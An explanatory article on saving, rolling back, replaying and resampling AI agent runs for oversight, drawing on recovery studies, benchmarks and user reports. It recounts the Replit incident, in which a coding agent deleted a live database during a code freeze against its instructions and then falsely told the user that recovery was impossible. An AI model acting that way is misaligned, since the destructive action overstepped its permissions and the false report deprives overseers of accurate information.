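# Snapshots, replay and resampling of AI agent runs as tools of oversight

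## What can be saved from an agent's run, and what can be done with it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending requests to banks or mail servers. One task may take hundreds of these tool calls, and some turn out to be mistakes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, a security study of how agents recover from failures, cite a business survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

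Software can save an agent partway through a run, restore it to an earlier point, replay the record of the run, or have the model redo a given step many times. Developers built these functions mostly to recover from crashes and find bugs. They are also useful for oversight, which means finding out what an agent did, correcting it, and judging how far to trust it next time.

### The agent loop

Every agent runs on the same basic cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a short description of the machine and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any requested call, appends the result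 to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

A run's trajectory is the ordered sequence of its model outputs, tool calls and tool results. In Codex, requests are stateless, meaning the server does not rely on a conversation stored from the previous call, so the harness sends the full history with every request. It adds new material to the end, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. Someone who wants to return to step 12 can cut the history just before it, which leaves the input the model had when it chose that step.

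A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items (Bolin calls this compaction). From then on the model works from the short version, so a record of the original messages alone no longer shows what the model saw. Codex also receives the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can open, so an operator can have enough to resume a run without being able to read all of it.

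### Three kinds of trace

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its invoices. It reads an invoice, gets a manager's approval, pays, fetches a receipt from the supplier's website and records the payment in a ledger. (Wu and colleagues use a workflow much like this, adapted from the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents.) Each step leaves something behind in up to three places.

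| Step | Transcript | Working state | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | The invoice's text, as the tool returned it | A downloaded file | No lasting change |
| Obtain approval | The request and the manager's answer | A flag that marks the payment as approved | No lasting change |
| Pay | The payment order and the bank's confirmation | A note that the payment step is complete | The money has moved |
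| Fetch the receipt | The receipt's text | A saved copy of the receipt | At most a line in the website's log |
| Record the payment | The command that wrote the entry | A new line in the ledger file | No lasting change |

The transcript is the stored text of the trajectory. It contains the command that wrote the ledger entry, but not the ledger itself. The ledger is part of the working state, along with other files, running programs, the contents of memory and the harness's notes on the job's progress. For many agents, the working state contains the main product. Bolin remarks that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine, and the closing message is only a notice that the code is there. The last column covers changes in outside services, such as changes to the bank's books.

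The company's setup determines what counts as working state and what counts as an outside service. If the ledger were an online accounting service instead of a local file, its new entry would move one column to the right, and a copy of the agent's machine would no longer include it.

### Five operations

A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of some or all of a running agent's state. Wu and colleagues treat an agent system as a set of "processes", used loosely to mean parts whose state changes independently, such as the conversation history, a helper agent or the file system. A checkpoint covers a subset K of those processes, called its recovery boundary. Some products save only the conversation and the position in the workflow, others save the project files, and others save the whole virtual machine. For the invoice agent, a checkpoint just after approval might hold the downloaded invoice, the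 approval flag and the conversation so far. Taking a checkpoint does not change the run, but it makes it possible to return to that point later.

**Rollback** restores the agent to an earlier checkpoint and continues from there. In Wu and colleagues' model, a rollback at time *t* returns the processes inside K to their saved states. Processes outside K have whatever states they kept or restarted with, and the outside world stays as it is at time *t*. Say the agent misreads a $400 invoice and asks the manager to approve $4,000. An operator who notices in time can restore the checkpoint from before the reading and let the agent read the invoice again. The mistake is harder to fix after the money has moved, because the rollback doesn't return it.

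Some rollback systems let the agent keep what it learned from a failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and adds a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent knows about its past mistakes when it tries again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates enforcement, which constrains an action before it occurs, from isolation, rollback and compensation, which deal with its effects afterwards. In the invoice case, a spending cap in the payment tool would be enforcement, and asking the supplier for a refund would be compensation.

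**Replay** runs a recorded trajectory again, with recorded outputs in place of some or all live calls, to find out what happened. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a replay tool that records an agent at each point where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. In a full replay, each of those points returns its recorded output. The invoice agent's software would receive the same invoice text, model outputs and bank confirmation as before, and neither the model nor the bank would get a new request. An investigator can then trace how the software handled each value.

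Chronicle also allows partial replay, called cut-point replay, in which chosen calls run live with new code and the results of the other calls come from the record. One of the six incidents in its test set is an invoice payment in the wrong currency. A developer can add a currency check to the payment tool, give the tool the faulty order from the record, and see whether the check stops it. Because the payment tool actually runs in this test, Chawla and Koul advise pointing any destructive tool at a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can do no harm.

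**Resampling** keeps the trajectory up to a chosen step (the prefix) fixed and has the model generate the next step, or the rest of the run, again. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how often the model would do the same thing from that point. A model's output is a draw from a probability distribution, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single draw is an inadequate basis for conclusions about why a model did something. The paper's method is to generate the text after a chosen point many times and study the spread. For the invoice agent, an operator could cut the transcript just before the request for $4,000 and have the model generate its next step 200 times. If the wrong amount comes up three times, the error is a rare slip. If it comes up 150 times, something about that invoice or those instructions reliably misleads the model.

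Sampling a single next step requires only the prefix (the transcript up to that point), because no tool has to run. Continuing the run to its end also requires responses to the agent's tool calls, which can come from a restored checkpoint or a simulation.

The prefix can also be given to a different model to see what that model would do. OpenAI does this before releasing a model. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes putting candidate models into realistic conversation contexts to estimate how often they will misbehave. The new model then continues a history it did not write, which causes problems of its own.

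**Re-enactment** rebuilds an incident's setting and runs a model in it again. It is the option left when nobody saved a checkpoint or the transcript has gaps, and investigators can use it to address either of the last two questions. To re-enact the invoice error, they would set up a dummy mailbox, a similar invoice and a fake bank, have someone play the manager, and give the agent its original instruction. Nothing holds the early steps fixed, so the agent may never reach the point where the original run went wrong. A re-enactment therefore provides stronger evidence about how a model tends to behave in a kind of situation than about one particular run.

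### Two words to watch

In machine learning, "checkpoint" very often means a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Restoring old weights brings back an older model without changing the agent's files. The saved state of a running agent is separate, and restoring it does not change the weights. "Model version" is a safer name for the saved weights, because "checkpoint" can then refer only to the agent's saved state.

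"Replay" causes more confusion, because many sources use it to mean resampling. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a replay function, which LangChain's *Use time travel* defines as a retry from a prior checkpoint. Steps before the checkpoint keep their saved results, while later steps run again, including model calls and outside requests, and may return something different. (A "fork" in LangGraph does the same after the user edits the saved state, and leaves the original history intact.) In the terms above, LangGraph's replay is a rollback followed by a fresh sample with live tools. A LangGraph replay of the invoice run from just after the approval therefore sends the bank a live payment order, whereas a full Chronicle replay sends the bank nothing. A forum version of OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also uses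 "replaying previous conversations" for a procedure in which a new model writes new replies.

### Older relatives

Computer scientists met most of these problems long before language models. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) asked how to record the joint state of several computing processes that exchange messages but share no clock. It compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, too wide for one picture, with photographers who cannot all shoot at once. Badly timed recordings can combine into a state that never existed. If two processes pass a single token back and forth, and the snapshot records the sender before it sends the token and the channel afterwards, the combined state contains two tokens. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm prevents this with marker messages that separate what a process sent before its snapshot from what it sent later. *A Survey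 of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) sorted methods of restarting failed systems from checkpoints into families. Some rely on checkpoints alone, while others also log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, so that a program can re-execute beyond its last checkpoint to the point of failure. The survey treats the outside world as something that cannot roll back, such as a printer that has printed a character or a cash machine that has paid out. Record-and-replay debugging uses logging to find bugs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla. It records what the operating system returns to a program and when the program is interrupted, then runs the program again with the recorded results, without repeating the original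 file operations. The paper lists "black box" analysis of failures in deployed systems as one use, which is close to what investigators now want from agents.

### The same state, a different next step

All this older work depends on determinism. Elnozahy and colleagues explicitly assume that a process that starts from the same state and receives the same unpredictable events at the same points always produces the same output. For rr, processors only need to be mostly deterministic, because the recording can capture the exceptions. In an agent, however, the component that decides what to do next is unpredictable.

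Two studies measured how much agents vary when they repeat the same task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 research questions and ran each question ten times with identical inputs. The agents had only three actions available (search, retrieve a document, give an answer), yet they averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) used office-style tasks with simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model. From run to run, the six models tested mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. What they put into the calls, such as search terms, dates and message wording, varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69.

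These figures compare whole runs, which makes them a little harder to interpret. Once two runs diverge, their later steps respond to different situations, so a difference between those steps need not mean that the model would choose differently in the same situation. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by finding points where separate runs are in equivalent states and comparing only the actions taken there. In one household task in a text-based simulation, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. From the same starting state, five of ten runs looked around first and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 possible pairs of runs chose the same first action, an agreement of 0.44. All ten runs had converged by the second countertop, acted identically from there, and completed the task.

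Variation between runs is often harmless. Yagubyan found no significant link between differences in the details of tool calls and task failure, though agents that varied in which tools they used failed more often. Consistency doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since in 5.5 to 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model, the runs took only one or two paths and the majority answer was still wrong. The models in these two studies are well behind the current frontier, so their exact rates should not carry over to newer models. But the saltshaker runs came from a more recent model, and they still split evenly on their first move.

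Restoring a checkpoint therefore fixes where the invoice agent starts, but not what it does next. It may send the same payment order, reword it, or reread the invoice. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this can undermine the usual safeguards for retried requests, which assume that the caller will send exactly the same request again. Conventional programs generally do, but a restored agent writes a fresh request, and a small change in the wording or the reference number can be enough for the receiving service to treat it as a new one.

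## How are agents rolled back, and how often does it work?

A rollback can restore only what the checkpoint saved. Wu and colleagues examined twelve agent systems and sorted them by what each one mainly restores: the framework's record of the job, the project's files, or the whole machine the agent works on. Developers call all three "checkpoints", so an operator can have a checkpoint that doesn't include what the agent damaged.

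### Framework state

LangGraph is a framework, a library of ready-made code for building agents. It represents a job as a graph of nodes, where a node might call a model or a tool. It runs the nodes in rounds called supersteps, and each round starts after every node scheduled for the previous one has run. If the developer has turned persistence on, LangGraph saves a snapshot to a database at each boundary between rounds. The snapshot contains the messages so far, the intermediate results and the list of nodes due to run next. LangGraph sets no default limit on how many snapshots it keeps. To go back, the application picks a snapshot from the run's history and restarts from there.

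CrewAI, another framework, divides a job into tasks for agents with different roles. By default it saves a checkpoint whenever a task finishes, but a developer can also have it save one after each model call or at any chosen moment. After a restore, CrewAI skips the tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete. With the default setting, an agent that crashes during the thirtieth tool call of a task therefore has to start that task again.

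Neither framework saves the agent's files or the programs it has started. Suppose the invoice agent adds a payment to its local ledger, and an operator then restores a LangGraph snapshot taken just before the agent added it. The conversation no longer mentions the entry, but the ledger still contains it. Unless the agent rereads the ledger, it will probably enter the payment again.

### Project files

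Coding agents usually save snapshots of files so they can roll them back. Cline, which works inside a programmer's editor, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, do this with Git, the standard program for recording successive versions of a folder. They keep the snapshots in a separate "shadow" Git store, which leaves the project's own history unchanged.

By default, Cline saves a checkpoint after file changes and terminal commands. Each checkpoint covers the whole workspace, including files that the programmer's own Git history doesn't track, and Cline links it to a point in the conversation. The user can restore the files, the conversation, or both. Restoring only the files keeps the record of what went wrong in the agent's conversation, but that conversation can also include passing test results for code that is no longer in the workspace.

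Hermes takes a snapshot before the agent uses a file-writing tool or runs one of a set of terminal commands that delete, move or overwrite files, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. A cleanup script with its own name isn't on that list, so running it doesn't trigger a snapshot. The feature is off by default because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up space. It keeps at most 20 snapshots per project, leaves out files over 10 MB, and skips folders with more than 50,000 files. It saves nothing when the agent's commands run inside a container. If a snapshot fails, the agent's action goes ahead anyway.

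People often edit the same files as the agent, which makes undoing the agent's work harder. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026), a study of recovery in 50 agent systems, describes a user of the coding agent Aider who undid a bad edit and lost work of their own that they hadn't committed to Git. To prevent this, Hermes records a fingerprint of each file as it last wrote it, and a rollback skips any file that no longer matches, on the assumption that a person has changed it since. The user can override this and restore everything. Hermes also takes a snapshot just before each rollback, so the user can reverse it. Keeping a person's edits means the restored folder may combine the agent's old files with the person's newer ones, a combination nobody has ever run or tested.

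After a rollback, the conversation may also no longer match the files. A full rollback in Hermes removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so if a user restores files from several turns back, the agent's conversation still refers to edits that no longer exist. Rollback can also miss edits made by sub-agents. In one of Hapuarachchi's cases, a user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, ran a revert command that undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

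File checkpoints generally leave out memory, running services, system software and anything outside the project folder. If the agent upgraded a system-wide library at step 12, restoring the files from step 10 does not undo the upgrade.

### The whole machine

E2B is a cloud service that provides sandboxes, each with its own disk, memory and running programs. A checkpoint saves all three. The developer's code has to request each checkpoint, and E2B then briefly pauses the sandbox to copy it. Restoring a checkpoint creates a new sandbox, and one checkpoint can start any number of sandboxes, which is convenient for resampling. A checkpoint also contains any passwords or keys that a program had loaded into memory.

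Even a copy of the whole machine may not contain the whole agent. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that some harnesses run their control program on a separate host and use the sandbox only to execute commands. The conversation is then on the host, and someone has to restore it separately, to the same step. *DeltaBox* also explains why files and memory have to be restored together. Restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since its memory was saved.

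Copying a whole machine is slow. When Dong and colleagues ran E2B on their own servers, a checkpoint took about 1.07 seconds and a restore 0.42 seconds. These delays are tolerable once an hour, but the test was a search procedure for coding tasks that saved and restored constantly. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of its total time.

### How DeltaBox makes checkpoints cheap

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox, a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In their coding runs, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files, so a full copy would mostly repeat the previous one.

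DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers. The agent writes only to the top layer but sees the combined contents of the stack. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. When the agent later edits an old file, DeltaBox copies only the changed 4 KB blocks into the new layer. A rollback switches the agent to the earlier stack, which takes the same time whether the target is two steps back or fifteen.

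DeltaBox checkpoints memory using fork, an operating-system function that clones a running program. The clone shares the original's memory until one of them writes to it, so cloning copies very little. At each checkpoint, the agent's program forks and DeltaBox freezes the clone. To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches the file layers and forks the frozen clone. It also writes the memory to disk in the background, in case it later has to discard the clone to free space.

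DeltaBox saves an agent's state while the model generates its next response, when the sandbox is idle. Each checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds and finishes before the model responds, so the agent never waits for it. Restoring takes an average of 1.86 milliseconds from a frozen clone and 9.29 milliseconds from the copy on disk. DeltaBox saves only between actions, when no file is half-written, and a restored program can't proceed until its files are in place.

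These figures come from recorded coding tasks, and Dong and colleagues designed the system for search and training, where agents constantly return to earlier steps. The same speed would let an operator keep a return point for every action. However, DeltaBox doesn't much expand the range of what can be recovered. It does not checkpoint the sandbox's operating-system kernel, its network connections or files outside the task's repository, and it does not undo changes on a remote server.

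### Saving only the disk

A simpler way to avoid copying memory is to keep nothing important in it. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine and saves only the disk after every turn. Its harness runs each command to completion before starting the next and forbids background processes. No program that the agent started is therefore still running when a turn ends, and everything that carries over to the next turn is on the disk. To restore, SPROUT boots a fresh machine from the saved disk and gives the model the matching conversation.

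SPROUT never takes a checkpoint partway through a turn. If the model requests three commands in one response, the state after the second command has no matching conversation from which the model could continue. The ban on background processes also prevents an agent from leaving a web server or debugger running while it works on something else.

Agents that operate graphical programs can't work under that restriction, because much of their work is held in a browser's memory. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, save the browser's memory and the files together. Restoring that saved state took about three seconds in both of their test environments, while repeating the ten actions that led to the same point took 15.7 seconds in one and 11.3 in the other. Repeating the actions was also less reliable, because pages load at different speeds and a click can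 land before its button appears.

Chai and colleagues check their restored environments by taking a screenshot and comparing what the agent sees and the task's score before and after. They caution that these checks catch visible failures but can't prove that the two states are equivalent. Two screens can look identical even if a timer, a queued request or a login session differs. Their procedure always introduces one such difference, because it closes all open network connections when it restores an environment. This matters to an investigator who restores an agent to learn why it misbehaved, because the cause might lie in something that wasn't restored.

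### Does going back help the agent finish?

A technically correct restore is only useful if the agent then does better. *AgentRewind* tests this with software tasks. The system saves the conversation and the project folder before each model decision. When the agent is stuck, it can call for a rewind. It chooses a checkpoint from a list of summaries and writes a note on what it tried and learned, which the system adds to the restored conversation. The system restores the steps before the checkpoint from the record instead of executing them again.

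The main test used 82 engineering assignments, each with an ordered list of five to twelve requirements that the agent could not see. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. The baseline agent in the table below kept working from its current state. All rows use GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded.

| Version | Tasks completed | Average progress through the requirements |
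|---|---|---|
| Keep going, no rewind | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| No note on the failed attempt | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% | 63.5% |

The methods in the last two rows are worse than not rewinding. Rewinding an agent's conversation but not its files leaves it with false beliefs about its project, and an agent without notes is liable to repeat its mistake. This is a problem for products that restore only the conversation or only the files. It also complicates using rollback for oversight, because an operator who wants a fresh second opinion from the agent might prefer to erase its memory of the first attempt.

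Rewinding saved work in one task, where an agent had to repair an astronomy software library and build a catalogue of image files while preserving six deliberately broken files that served as tests. Under every strategy, the agent repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that fixed the six broken files by overwriting them. The agent that kept going tried to recreate the broken files, but their contents no longer matched the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. A version that started over after each failure got the files back each time but lost the repairs, and it failed in various ways over 26 attempts. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and the original files, and met all ten requirements.

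Rewinding worked much less often when a run was already in serious trouble. Starting from 50 endpoints where an agent had repeatedly failed the same requirement, AgentRewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for an agent that received the same prompt to try something different but could not rewind. The other 35 AgentRewind runs failed despite a complete record, a matching set of files and a reliable test of success.

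SPROUT's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the information that accompanies a restore. In SPROUT, after an attempt fails its tests, the same model reads the test results, chooses a step to return to and writes the first action of the new attempt. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, this raised the share that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 42.5% in a single attempt to 85.8%. When Liu and colleagues kept the restore but removed the suggested first action, the share was 49.6%. When they kept the suggestion but hid the details of the failed tests, it was 53.1%. Both reduced versions did worse than four fresh attempts, which solved 68.1%. The version without suggestions also launched fewer new attempts than the full method (183 against 325), so the comparison between those two is not quite even.

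### What users report

Recovery seems to work much less well for ordinary users, who don't have the automatic check that benchmarks apply to every attempt. Hapuarachchi collected public evidence up to 9 November 2026 on 38 systems in practical use and 12 research prototypes. He looked for reports in which an identifiable person had used a recovery function in a real run, and graded the outcome. Of 128 such reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the other 10 were unclear.

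Functions that restore state did worst. Of 27 reports of resuming from a checkpoint, one described a full recovery, 13 a partial recovery and 13 a failure. Users typically complained that a session resumed only after they deleted leftover lock files by hand, or that it came back without its settings. Rollback fully recovered the run in one report out of 15. Logs did better, with 7 of 25 reports describing a full recovery and none an outright failure, because people could use the record to work out what had happened and repair it.

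These numbers are weak evidence of how often rollback fails. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was issues on GitHub, where programmers report bugs, and users rarely file an issue when a rollback works. Hapuarachchi says that the counts are not a failure rate. Each system also has at most one report per function, so a product with a million successful rollbacks and one public complaint can be counted once, as a failure.

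The estimated success rate depends heavily on how much more likely failed rollbacks are to be reported than successful ones. If we count the 14 rollback reports without a full recovery as failures, and a failed rollback is *r* times as likely as a successful one to produce a public report, the estimated odds of success are *r* to 14. Rollback then works about 42% of the time if failures are ten times as likely to be reported, about 88% if they are a hundred times as likely, and about 99% if they are a thousand times as likely. The true value of *r* is unknown, and even if it were known, a sample of 15 would leave a wide margin of error.

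The comparison between functions should be more robust, since the same people file reports about all of them. But part of the gap could arise because people often mention logs in bug reports after using them to diagnose the bug, whereas they tend to mention rollback when the bug is in rollback itself.

A fairer estimate needs a sample that doesn't depend on complaints. *AgentRewind*'s 50 failed runs are one such sample, although they come from a benchmark. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) uses recorded agent runs and reports that after an action had partly completed, about one in four continuations ended with the task's rules violated. For now, the public reports are best read as a list of ways recovery goes wrong. Most are the failures described above, in which the checkpoint left something out or the restore removed something the user wanted to keep.

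### The Replit database

The best-known rollback of an agent's mistake nearly didn't happen because the agent said it was impossible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent had instructions to change nothing without permission.

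Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he wrote on 19 July that the agent had told him rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. (Fortune says that he recovered the data manually. Both accounts agree that the data came back and that the agent had been wrong.)

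The correct answer was already public. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post for the company that supplied Replit's databases, had described a new feature that restored an app's code and data together to any checkpoint. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a similar description from Replit's documentation. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made its answer up or didn't know about the feature. In either case, an agent's statement that something is unrecoverable, or that everything is back to normal, is weak evidence. The operator should check such statements against the system that holds the checkpoints.

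Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes, including an automatic separation between the development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation should make a repeat less likely, but it also means that one click no longer restores everything. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, which covers only the development database. The user has to restore the live database separately, to a chosen moment. This is reasonable, because rolling back a live database would also erase whatever customers had entered since the checkpoint. But a user in Lemkin's position today could click "rollback" and restore the app without recovering the deleted data.

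### Someone has to notice

Rollback depends on a person or a test to detect that the current state is bad. In the cases above, SPROUT relied on a test suite, AgentRewind on a hidden list of requirements, and Replit on a customer who noticed that his records were gone. AgentRewind lets the agent decide when to go back, but it still needs outside checks to show that the agent is stuck. An action that passes every check, such as copying a customer list to the wrong place or quietly loosening a file's permissions, would not prompt the agent to rewind or the operator to investigate.

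An agent's mistake can do more damage the later someone notices it. Suppose the invoice agent, which needs five steps per invoice, is recording its eighth payment at step 40. While doing so, it tidies the company's supplier list and accidentally swaps two suppliers' account numbers. A bookkeeper spots the swap at step 90, after the agent has processed ten more invoices. Two of those came from the affected suppliers, so the agent paid them to the wrong accounts, but it paid the other eight correctly.

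Restoring the checkpoint from just before step 40 removes the bad edit and the fifty steps that followed it, forty of which were legitimate work. The rollback discards eight correct ledger entries, eight saved receipts and eight approvals that a manager has to give again. It also discards the agent's record of ten payments that the bank has already made, so the agent may make them again.

More frequent checkpoints would hardly help. If the harness saves only after every tenth step, the last clean checkpoint comes after step 30, and the rollback also loses the nine good steps from 31 to 39. Saving after every step, which DeltaBox makes practical, recovers those nine. How many of the other fifty are lost depends entirely on when somebody notices the error. If the bookkeeper had spotted the swap at step 45, the rollback would have undone only one invoice. If someone reviewed the supplier list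 every 20 steps and always caught such errors, the average loss would be about ten steps.

Hermes can also restore a single file, so the operator could bring back the old supplier list, keep the rest and correct the two payments by hand. This works here because the damage started in one file and it is easy to tell which later steps used it. In a software project where fifty later edits build on a bad one, working out what the bad edit affected may take longer than redoing the steps. Restoring only the file would also leave the swapped account numbers in the conversation, where the agent could pick them up again.

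Asking a person to approve actions in advance lets them catch a mistake before it does damage, but only if they actually check each action. In another of Hapuarachchi's cases, someone using Google's Gemini CLI got tired of a stuck installation and clicked "allow always", and the agent then deleted their home folders. Of the 22 reports on human approval in his study, 7 described a full recovery and 9 described a failure.

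Rollback tools also delete old checkpoints. If every step of the invoice job produced a snapshot, Hermes's default limit of 20 would delete the clean one at step 60, thirty steps before the bookkeeper looked. The database history behind Replit's rollback typically went back no more than seven days, according to Soto. Lemkin tried his rollback within a day or so. Some agent incidents have been discovered only months later, after limits like these would have removed the state an operator would want to restore.

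## What happens when the action has already reached the outside world?

Restoring the invoice agent does not restore the bank, the mailbox or the cloud service it acted on. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, which Zheng and colleagues trace to research on crash recovery from the 1980s. Under the classical rule, set out in the survey by Elnozahy and colleagues, a program must save enough information before sending anything out to be sure it can return to the state from which it sent it. After a crash, the program returns to that state and at worst sends exactly the same message again, which the receiver can recognise as a repeat, whereas an agent may write a different message.

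### What a rollback puts together

In simplified notation, the model of rollback from Wu and colleagues gives this combined state:

*X* = ( *S*(*t*₀), *ρ*, *W*(*t*₁) )

Here *S*(*t*₀) is the saved state, *ρ* the state of the agent's unsaved parts and *W*(*t*₁) the outside world at the moment of the rollback. Each part can be accurate even if the three have never occurred together. The invoice agent's saved status, "approved but not yet paid", was true at *t*₀ and the bank's record of the payment is true at *t*₁, but no uninterrupted run would contain both at the same time.

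Wu and colleagues therefore ask for "execution continuity". Anything important that the agent carries across a rollback, such as a passed test or a manager's approval, must still fit a history that could have happened without the rollback. They found five ways that ordinary, correctly working rollbacks break this rule.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage: the checkpoint omits something that later steps need | An agent checks a configuration file and notes that it passed. After a crash the file comes back from its original template, and the agent installs a version nobody checked. | 67.2% |
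| Inconsistent checkpoint: the restored parts come from different moments | The conversation includes a passed test, but the files date from before the fix that made it pass. | 28.2% |
| External mismatch: the outside world has changed since the checkpoint | A restored mailing list of current employees still includes someone who has left. | 11.4% |
| Diverging replay: a repeated step comes out differently | A test of randomly chosen cases finds a bug. After a rollback it draws other cases and passes. | 67.7% |
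| Unrecorded external effect: the effect remains but the agent's record of it is gone | An agent obtains a new access key, crashes before noting it and obtains another. The first key stays active and nobody keeps track of it. | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues calculated these percentages by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), for a total of 1,735 runs. They picked one random checkpoint per run, restored it with the system's own tools and checked for each failure. To test for diverging replay, they repeated the steps after the checkpoint three times. They counted a discrepancy if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, so the percentages measure how often a rollback created a hazard, not how often it caused damage.

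Saving more of the machine's state removed some of these hazards but not others. E2B, which saves the whole sandbox, had no incomplete or inconsistent checkpoints, whereas CrewAI had incomplete coverage in 328 of its 347 runs. E2B's repeated steps still diverged in 175 runs.

The 2.3% figure for unrecorded external effects is low because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated households, and few had lasting effects through an outside service. An agent that pays invoices has such effects in every run, so the figure is a poor guide to its risk.

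The risk from diverging replay also grows with repetition. If an outcome has probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 5% outcome and 20 tries, that is about 64%. Suppose a randomised test catches a certain bug 95% of the time. A developer who keeps restoring the checkpoint from before the test, perhaps believing that the test is flaky, will probably get the bug through within 20 tries. If each rollback also erases the failed result, the final record contains only the test that passed. A log of rollbacks, kept somewhere that rollback cannot change, would reveal the other attempts.

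### One approval, two payments

Wu and colleagues built the invoice workflow in LangGraph with a single node that pays the invoice and fetches the receipt. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after the node finishes. If the payment succeeds but the receipt fails to arrive, the node stops, and the latest checkpoint is still the one saved just after the approval.

| Moment | Agent's state | Bank's books |
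|---|---|---|
| Manager approves | Approved, not paid | No payment |
| Agent pays, then crashes | No saved record of the payment | $400 under reference A |
| System restores the checkpoint | Approved, not paid | $400 under reference A |
| Agent continues | Approved, paid | $400 under A and $400 under B |

The restored state is authentic and intact. The manager did approve the invoice, and the agent has no record of having used that approval. The bank has no reason to object because the second order has its own reference number. An auditor would see two ordinary-looking payments and would have to compare them with the approvals to notice that only one had been approved.

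Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B. Their simulated bank detected duplicate payments by reference number. All ten runs that were restored to a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Ten runs of one model can't establish a general rate, but the result isn't surprising, because the agent made up a long random reference for each payment and two such references practically never match. Any setup where the agent invents the reference and then loses its memory of it should fail in much the same way, unless the agent checks the bank's records before paying.

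The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues collected user reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and found problems with repeated or leftover effects in all of them. These included repeated emails from CrewAI and repeated card charges in n8n, a tool for automating office work. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

An agent can repeat an action without any rollback. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* studies agents that write short programs to make several changes at once, such as adding a product to a basket and then ordering it. If the program fails halfway, the agent usually rewrites it and runs it again, including the part that had worked. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the main sample, 20 duplicated something, 4 deleted things the user already had and 6 made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.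 In all 30, the damage was still there at the end of the run. Nearly all of the confirmed cases come from one simulated shopping service, and few involve models from 2026, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. Still, they suggest that a good deal of harm would remain even if every duplicate were prevented.

### Changing the order

Changing when the agent records the payment doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can still crash between paying and recording. If it pays first, it will pay again after the crash, and if it records first, the invoice will be marked as paid but the supplier will never get the money.

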